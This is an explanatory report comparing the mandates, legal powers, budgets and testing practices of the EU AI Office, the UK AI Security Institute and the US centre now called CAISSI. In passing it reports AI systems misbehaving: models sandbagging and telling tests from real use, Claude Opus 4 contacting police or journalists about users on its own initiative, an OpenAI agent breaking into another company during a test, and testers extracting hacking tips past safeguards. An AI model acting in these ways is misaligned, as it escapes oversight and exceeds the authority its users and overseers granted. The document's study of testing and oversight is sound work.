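# Government AI evaluation bodies in the EU, UK and US: their mandates, powers and budgets

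## What government AI evaluation bodies are and how the three began

A government AI evaluation body tests AI models and reports on their capabilities, risks and safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office, a regulator that tests models as part of its work, in early 2024. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body has had three names and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The most important models for all three come from frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

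### What an evaluation is

In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. They usually want to know how much the model can do at its best and how easily somebody could misuse it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block them, and these measures are called safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a test of that skill, even if it could write the code, so testers who want to measure skill ask for a version without the safeguards. The American centre, then called CAISI, reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. To measure how easily a model can be misused, testers leave the safeguards on and see which dangerous requests still succeed.

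A recent chemistry test, DualChem, gives some evidence about both the capabilities of AI models and their safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with the American centre. Its 600 questions cover matters such as synthesis procedures, where the same process can yield a useful substance or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67%. It also found that models usually answered questions even when they had flagged them as open to harmful use.

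AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how testers arrive at a success rate. It covers a model that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The harder test used a cyber range, a mock corporate network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. An attempt counts as a full success only if the model completes all of them. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the testers repeat the whole exercise. Mythos Preview, the first model to take over the network, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

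The measured success rate is therefore 30%, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 11% to about 60%. A 30% rate is not reassuring for a defender, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same range, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few runs, the uncertainty around 3 in 10 and around 6 in 10 overlaps heavily, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the model had improved. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model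 had completed it before.

AISI calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". The mock networks in the April tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, so it is unclear how the model would do against a well-run company. The score also depends on how much the testers spend. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reported Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more tokens it used (tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and for which its users pay). Each success rate therefore applies to a given budget, and an attacker with more money might exceed it.

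Test scores can also mislead. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of booking a flight with an AI agent, a model that carries out a chain of actions on its own. A test that checks only whether the flight was booked will pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake along the way. To catch the mistake, testers have to read the full record of the agent's actions, which takes far more work than checking an answer.

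A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a developer releases a model to the public, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Other tests come after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so no government could recall it after that. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's official page, lists a later assessment of the model.

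### Why governments test for themselves

Frontier developers test their own models and publish the results, but governments have reason not to rely on these reports alone, because developers have incentives to slant them. A company may play down a danger so that it can release a product, or overstate a dangerous capability because it makes the model look impressive. Mythos Preview led to a dispute of this kind. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, a model from the rival developer OpenAI, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set out the sceptics' case and then examined it.

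An official deciding whether to warn banks and hospitals cannot settle that argument from Anthropic's own publications. AISI's test helped because it was a measurement by people with no commercial stake in the model. By 14 April, a week after the announcement, Willison was describing it as independent analysis that backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at finding security vulnerabilities. The test did not settle the whole argument, since a takeover of an undefended mock network is compatible with much of what the sceptics said about real-world effects.

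A government also needs questions that the models have never seen. Models learn from public text, and a widely circulated test can end up in that text. A high score may then reflect memory. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, made this point to FedScoop when explaining why the data behind DualChem stays out of circulation. The argument suits Scale, which sells tests, but it applies to any exam. Fenkell also said that the government chose chemistry as the subject. This suggests another advantage of a public tester, which can draw on colleagues who know which weapons and attacks to worry about. CAISI convened the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of such experts from across the US government, which gives regular feedback on evaluations.

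The Associated Press compares government AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. AI testing differs in two ways. Car testers can buy a car from a dealer, but AI testers can get an unreleased model only from its developer. The road safety agency can also turn its findings into rules, which the British and American AI testers cannot do.

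Not everyone thinks the case for government testing is clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the work of private evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for a government tester if the largest companies hire their own testers. One fair reply is that a company can limit a private firm's access or stop using the firm, but this is almost as true of a public body that depends on the developers' goodwill.

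### Three origins

The British body was conceived first, in April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In the declaration they signed there, the participating governments identified particular danger at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They named both deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Those two areas have remained among the main subjects of government testing. In February 2025 the UK government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and kept the abbreviation AISI.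 The change caused some confusion, and Willison still wrote "AI Safety Institute" fourteen months later.

The US AI Safety Institute was founded in the same month as the British one. President Joe Biden's administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's AI standards and guidelines are voluntary. The two institutes ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST lists among the US body's past work.

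On 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and presented the new centre as supporting innovation. Under the statement, the centre would stay inside NIST and continue testing models. FedScoop judged at the time that its primary role looked largely unchanged.

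The centre's third name, CAISSI, appeared in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name CAISSI within two weeks, and the timing and wording both suggest that the order prompted the change. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, but Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order's term includes everything under the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would seem to include spam filters. The centre's published list of tasks is almost word for word the 2025 list, with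 "SI" in place of "AI".

NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a forum of some 280 companies, universities and other organisations, also changed its name, becoming the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium about a year after the institute's first renaming, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The name changes make the two bodies easy to confuse, but the consortium advises on measurement and is separate from the centre that tests the models.

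The European Union's work on an institution to govern AI began instead as part of drafting a law, the EU AI Act, and dates back to 2021, well before any summit. The AI Office opened within the European Commission, the EU's executive, in early 2024, the same year the Act became law. Evaluating general-purpose models is one of its core activities and it has a unit for AI safety, so it has joined the institutes in international meetings as their European counterpart.

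### The "first wave", and where the AI Office departs from it

By the autumn of 2024, seven jurisdictions had a body of roughly this kind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three of them as a "first wave" shaped by the British example: the British institute, the American institute and a Japanese institute founded in February 2024. These were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, and they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than a general responsibility for AI. Their work centred on safety evaluations, and their research, standards and international cooperation developed around these.

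The AI Office is also technical and governmental, but it enforces a law that lets it demand information from developers, whereas the British and American bodies have to ask. Araujo and colleagues therefore treated it as a distinct institution that emerged at the same time as the first wave but had a "much broader and stronger mandate".

Two years later, parts of the study's description are out of date. Both the British and the American body have dropped "safety" from their names. The study suggested that a second wave of institutes, with more emphasis on innovation, might begin in France, but within a year the United States had added "innovation" to the name of its own first-wave institute. The study's point that the institutes lack regulatory powers has held up better. NIST still describes the American centre's dealings with developers as "voluntary agreements", and no statute obliges developers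 to give AISI access. The study also recorded critics' worry that closeness to industry, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial. That worry follows fairly directly from the lack of powers, since an institute that depends on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The three bodies run similar tests, but they differ in their mandates, their legal power to compel information, the access they get by agreement, their power to act on what they find, their money and staff, their place in national security work, and their independence from politicians and industry. Each of these differences affects what a body can find out or whether its findings reach the people who govern. Judging them requires some idea of what a government needs to know about frontier AI.

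## Strategic awareness: what a government needs to know about frontier AI

Strategic awareness is a government's current and usable knowledge of what frontier AI can do, who has it, where it is heading and what this means for the government's decisions. Knowledge is current if it describes the models that exist now, and usable if the official making a decision can understand it and still has time to act.

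Writers on AI policy have not settled on one name for strategic awareness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "situational awareness" for nearly the same idea: the ability to monitor emerging AI capabilities and risks and to understand the implications for national security and society. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* uses "strategic foresight", with more weight on predicting trends. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) uses "strategic awareness" for anyone's understanding of the present and the likely future, including that of companies and private citizens. Technical researchers, however, often use "situational awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

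Strategic awareness differs from compliance checking, which establishes whether a firm obeys a rule. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on what its models can do. Egan and colleagues recount that it published only a brief document on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch, and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. An inspector could have recorded the delay without learning whether the model was dangerous. A firm can also obey every rule and still surprise the government. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, notes that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A dangerous model could therefore stay below the threshold.

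A score from a scientific test is only part of what an official needs to know. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, a result that most virologists in one survey had not expected before 2030. A health minister who learns this still does not know whether a lack of expert advice is what stops most people from making a dangerous virus, who will be able to use the model, or whether to spend more on vaccines.

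Intelligence collection uncovers what an adversary is hiding. Governments need it to follow some foreign developers, but commercial companies that officials can approach openly hold much of the information governments lack. An intelligence agency may also obtain a technical document but have nobody on staff who can judge its importance.

### Four steps that must all succeed

For a government to learn about a new capability, its staff or others working for it must obtain access to the model or information about it, test the model, interpret the results, and report their conclusion to someone who can act on it in time.

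Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find serious flaws in the software that runs water plants. If the developer does not share the model, no official finds out. If it shares the model but leaves the safeguards on, testers may see only refusals and conclude that the model lacks the skill. Testers might also measure the skill correctly but rate the finding as minor because they do not know that many water plants run old software that nobody updates. Or they might understand the danger but send their report to a department with no responsibility for water. In all four cases, the minister who could have warned the plants does not learn of the danger. Poor testing and poor interpretation may do more harm than a lack of access, because they can leave the minister falsely reassured.

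The arithmetic shows why one weak step matters so much. Let each step have a probability of success, given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance that the government ends up informed is then the product of the four:

P(informed) = P(access) × P(test) × P(interpret) × P(deliver)

This product can never exceed the smallest of the four numbers. With made-up values of 0.9 for the first three steps and 0.2 for delivery, it is about 15%. A government in this position would gain very little by hiring better testers, since even perfect testing would raise the product only to about 16%. Doubling the chance of delivery to 0.4 would raise it to about 29%.

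Failures to deliver information have had grave consequences before. Egan and colleagues cite the independent commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, which concluded that the US government already held the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was scattered across agencies and nobody put it together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports a milder version of the problem in AI policy, where policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI and those they get tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

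Testing is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

### What a government has to know

Officials can learn a fair amount about released models by using them. Unreleased models are harder to examine but more useful for early warning. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. According to Egan and colleagues, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models tend to show a capability soon after a frontier model does. Testing an unreleased model therefore shows what a much wider group of people, including criminals, may be able to do later.

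Governments also need to know how far developers are using AI to speed up their own research. If models become good at this, capabilities could advance very quickly without any new product reaching the public. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate AI research would make it much harder for governments to restrain AI later, because people could make rapid progress just by running it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such restraint, but some developers also think governments need to see more. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* links the emergence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, to a need for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and inform policymakers. Laws that apply only once a company puts a model on the market may miss internal use.

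A government that knows what a model can do may still be wrong about which countries or groups can use it, because that depends on how secure the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few in a single cluster, so a thief avoids nearly all of the cost. The theft may also be impossible to undo, since it is hard to prove that every copy is gone.

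Incidents, such as AI-enabled attacks or safeguard failures, provide evidence that tests before release cannot. Bengio and colleagues note that the lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well developers' precautions work. Developers have reasons not to disclose problems, including those they find in their own tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rival models. Egan and colleagues infer from this episode that a developer that looks for problems and publishes them can appear less safe than one that says nothing.

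The position of foreign developers matters for trade and defence as well as safety. IFP gives the example of export controls, where officials need to know how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. In 2024, 64.5% of the AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most leading developers are therefore foreign to officials in London and Brussels, who need to know about companies whose main offices and research staff are largely in another country.

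### What developers know and governments do not

Bengio and colleagues treat the gap in knowledge between developers and everybody else as a problem that would remain even if the science of testing were perfect. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal evaluations. They publish only part of this. Protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure are legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted material without permission. Information about training data would help officials assess risks, because removing certain material can prevent a model from learning about biological threats.

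Outsiders cannot close the gap by building and studying a similar model, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Testing a finished model does not close the gap either. AISI has tested leading models from several developers, but its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

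Even full disclosure would leave much unknown, because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave or explain why it produces a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. Strategic awareness cannot remove this dilemma, but it can give officials decent evidence of a danger sooner after it appears.

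Governments also know things that developers do not, and in fields such as nuclear weapons a good assessment needs knowledge from both. A company can find out that its model answers questions about nuclear physics, but only people with access to classified information can judge which answers would help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on this since early 2024.

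### The case for a technical team in government

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government is responsible for national security, while companies have most of the technical expertise. They doubt that companies will keep sharing information voluntarily as competition grows and precautions become more expensive. One frontier developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. They also argue that information is useful only if somebody can interpret it, so they want CAISI to be the central source of technical expertise for the whole US government, while other agencies keep their specialists. They want Congress to give CAISI considerably more money.

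IFP reaches a similar conclusion from questions that policymakers cannot currently answer: how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk, whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden features that would let an outsider control or misuse them), and whether an attacker could exploit the AI systems already running on the government's classified networks. IFP argues that the market will not supply the answers, so the government needs its own team of specialists with the authority and access to find them. It points to spring 2026, when new models with strong cyber skills caught much of the federal government unprepared despite more than a year of warnings.

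The last example supports only part of the argument. If the warnings had been available for a year, a lack of information cannot have been the only problem. Officials may also have failed to understand the warnings or to act on them. A technical team could help officials understand such warnings but could not make them act.

### Whether others could supply the same knowledge

Governments might be able to get this knowledge without employing the testers themselves. Universities and private firms can often hire specialists more easily than a ministry can. Even IFP accepts that much of the research on tests for backdoors and resistance to attack can take place outside government, and that industry is already very good at measuring general capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* shows that outsiders can inform governments on a large scale. More than 100 experts contributed, and over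 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. However, the report reviews existing research, so it cannot provide officials with current information about unreleased models.

Specialised contractors could do some of the more sensitive work. The United States has 44 federally funded research and development centres, institutions outside the civil service that work on long-term problems for the government. Their staff can see sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot, and the Commerce Department already uses one for cybersecurity. Intelligence agencies have the advantage of holding secret information and having established ways of getting it to national leaders.

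The America First Policy Institute wants more expertise inside government. It argues that a small office like Epoch AI could have foreseen AI's rising demand for energy years in advance. But Epoch AI is a private organisation, and the institute's evidence includes research published in 2022, so the knowledge already existed outside government. The example supports employing people who can read such research and explain its consequences to officials, but it does little to show that the government must produce the research itself.

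Egan and colleagues accept a role for academics and research centres but argue that the government must limit what it shares with them, because many of the risks involve classified information. To show the limits of relying on intelligence agencies, the America First Policy Institute gives the example of Chinese companies that train their own models on the answers of American models to copy their abilities. American agencies have the authority to monitor these companies but lack a clear motive to do so and have little regular contact with AI developers. Relying on contractors is also difficult, since a government without experts of its own cannot easily tell a good report from a bad one.

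A government can probably buy much of its routine testing, but it needs its own staff to choose the questions, check the answers, run the most sensitive tests and explain the results to ministers. The number of staff required is much less clear, because the arguments on both sides rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and a few examples.

### Four tests for comparing the bodies

Evaluation bodies can be compared on coverage, depth, speed and uptake by decision-makers. Coverage and depth depend mostly on access and testing, speed depends on all four steps, and uptake shows whether delivery worked.

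Coverage is the share of important models, developers and subjects that a body can examine. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems over two years, a large number for a public body. But testing many models can still leave a serious gap if one leading developer does not take part. In late 2025, Egan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the British and American bodies early access, while it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared with the US government. A body may also test many models yet know nothing about the theft of model weights or the use of AI inside companies.

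Depth is how closely a body can examine each model. In the shallowest tests, testers type questions into a public product. They learn more with safeguards removed, and more still with information about training and the developer's internal test results. Depth also depends on the testers' skill and effort. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A less persistent team might have concluded that the safeguards worked. With a fixed staff, a body that tests more models has less time for each.

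Speed here means how soon a decision-maker learns of a capability after it appears. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is fast, although Anthropic already had the model before then. Government policy usually moves much more slowly. In the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI plan in January 2025 and the plan's delivery in July, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled, according to Egan and colleagues. Barnett writes that some changes, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights, are almost impossible to reverse, and that governments may not recognise a point of no return when they reach it. Even a thorough finding may therefore be worth very little if it arrives late.

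Uptake means that decision-makers receive a finding, understand it and take it into account. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because much of the advice is confidential. The New York Times reported that AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some signs are visible, such as having staff who work close to a country's leader or giving regular briefings to particular officials. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the British prime minister, so one person could take a result from the testers to the head of government. In the United States, the America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and leaders of certain congressional committees. Uptake does not require officials to follow the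 testers' advice, since a minister can understand a warning and still decide that the risk is worth taking.

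## Mandates: what each body is told to do, and by whom

An evaluation body's mandate is the set of tasks assigned to it by a source such as a statute, a president's executive order or a minister's decision. Both the tasks and their legal source vary between bodies. The tasks affect what a body finds out, because a small staff has little time to study dangers outside its remit. The legal source mostly affects how easily the tasks can be changed, and therefore how long they last.

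### Three bodies and their instructions

The AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three. The EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission does this through the office. All providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also identify and reduce risks to society. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office may test a model itself if the information it has demanded from the provider is insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists has warned of a systemic risk.

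Testing in Brussels is therefore primarily for enforcement. The office can still learn a lot about frontier AI from it, but Christoph warns that enforcement might only produce paperwork that satisfies the law without giving anyone usable information about safety.

The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision and can still reorganise it. But it cannot drop the supervision that the AI Act requires, because amending the Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

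AISI has no founding statute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and takes its instructions from ministers. The government's paper introducing the institute in November 2023 gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its tasks were to test advanced models, carry out safety research and share information with policymakers, companies and other countries. Ministers can change this mandate without asking Parliament. Even so, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes AISI as more influential within its government than the American centre, and says it helps inform regulation and has partnerships with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

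The American centre's tasks come mainly from the Commerce Secretary's statement of June 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and are not set out in a statute either. Under the Secretary's statement, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards and acts as companies' main point of contact in the government.

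The centre is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd task for a testing body. If its test results strengthened the case for such regulation, its staff would have to argue against a conclusion that their own evidence supports.

The Action Plan recommends more tasks for the centre, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The centre should examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. It should help intelligence agencies and other departments gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It should also publish guidance for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations, hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, and work with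 the Pentagon's research agency on making models easier to understand and control. Because these are recommendations, a president could replace them by publishing a new plan.

President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework for early access. Developers could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. CNA reported that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing before release, but that role too depends on a presidential decision.

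### What the new names changed

When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs and discrimination, which the 2023 plans had listed as subjects for evaluation, therefore largely fell out of its remit. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and kept its research on whether people could lose control of advanced models.

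Observers disagreed about the American change, which came four months later. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found the Commerce Secretary's language somewhat contradictory, because the Secretary promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop those standards from limiting innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has drafted much of the recent AI legislation in the House, later said that the two versions of the centre had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk.

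The task lists mostly support those who saw continuity. Tests for cyber and biological risks remained. The clearest addition was work on foreign competitors, and the centre later published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. The Commerce statement doesn't mention loss of control, and its word "demonstrable" seems to favour dangers that testers can already show over those they can only anticipate. But the three risks it names are examples, and the Action Plan includes research on controlling AI systems, which covers part of the subject. The plan also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. That affected NIST's advice to other organisations more than the centre's own tests.

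The order that introduced the centre's latest name, CAISSI, applies only to official communications and other non-statutory documents, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. The name could change so quickly because no statute contained it.

### More tasks for Brussels

The AI Office's remit became wider, while the British remit became somewhat narrower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and delays some of its requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. Christoph described two new responsibilities for the office in the version under negotiation in May, which may differ in detail from the final law. The office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT,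 which OpenAI builds on its own models, would seem to qualify. The office would also become the only supervisor of AI systems within very large online platforms, an EU category that includes the biggest social networks and marketplaces.

Christoph argues that these responsibilities worsen an existing staff shortage. Only around 35 of the office's roughly 145 employees supervise the most powerful models, according to estimates in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. If some of those 35 have to examine a shopping site's recommendation system, they have less time to study a new frontier model.

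The argument depends on the same people doing both jobs. If the Commission hired separate staff for the platforms, the wider mandate would take little away from frontier work. It might even help, because an office that supervises products as well as models can see what goes wrong in everyday use. But hiring is slow because the AI industry pays better than the EU, so for now the new tasks probably do take time away from the old ones.

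In the United States, City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued that the American centre had the right focus but needed more capacity. Obernolte told a committee in June that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the money then on offer.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted the Commission to supervise the full range of AI risks. She told Dagens PS that it must resist the temptation to spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Both subjects were in the news in August 2026, after the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber capabilities and an OpenAI agent had broken into another AI company during a test.

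Her point has legal support in the EU, since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks to society generally. An office that looked only at hacking and loss of control would leave part of the law unenforced and could miss a serious harm that arrived gradually. But national authorities already deal with some everyday harms, such as the misuse of personal data, and very few public bodies can test what a frontier model can do. The AI Office therefore has good reason to give priority to frontier testing, but not to stop addressing other risks.

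### Attempts to put the American centre into law

Congress spent much of 2026 considering a statutory mandate for the American centre. Representative Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June with a Democrat and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later.

The bill would mostly write the centre's existing work into law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as published in the text of 16 June, would keep the centre in NIST under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, and support voluntary standards. The listed risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Unlike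 the 2025 statement, the bill also covers classified evaluations.

Some of the new provisions would help the centre's findings reach decision-makers. The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Each year the Commerce Secretary would report to Congress on new capabilities that might affect national or economic security, including those the director expected in the coming years.

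The bill would give the centre no power to make or enforce rules, and it would bar any government from using information a developer gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. A government that learned of a danger through the centre would need another source for the same facts before it could regulate. This limit may make developers more willing to share information. The section would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

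The June text did not list AI systems that carry out AI research on their own among its risks. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to include them. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would add "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" where the centre considered it practicable and appropriate. It would also have the centre track how well AI systems contribute to scientific breakthroughs. The June text would already let the centre evaluate any AI system that its director considered relevant, so the amendment would mainly draw attention to the risk of autonomous AI research.

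Transformer reports that H.R. 9363 calls for a study on moving the centre out of NIST, but under the text of 16 June the Commerce Secretary "may" conduct one and doesn't have to. The study would consider making the centre a separate agency within the Commerce Department or transferring it to another agency there. Two people told Transformer that some members of Congress have privately discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, out of concern that the Commerce Department's role of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the centre there might bring it closer to weapons experts, but would also take time and attention away from testing during the transition.

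The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would change the centre's job much more. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and retain a licensed auditor to check their compliance, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

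Licensing auditors could extend the centre's reach, because private firms would examine more companies than a small public staff can. But the centre would have to spend time assessing the auditors, and it would learn less about the models first-hand unless it kept its own testers.

The draft would also override many state laws on how developers build AI models, which made most Democrats reluctant to support it. The sponsors split it into separate bills and put the requirement for outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that the House Science Committee had approved its share of the bills but that none of them had reached the House floor.

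Obernolte still hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027, according to a 24 November article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The November elections had given Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that were less strict, and add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced. At the beginning of December 2026, the centre therefore still had no statute.

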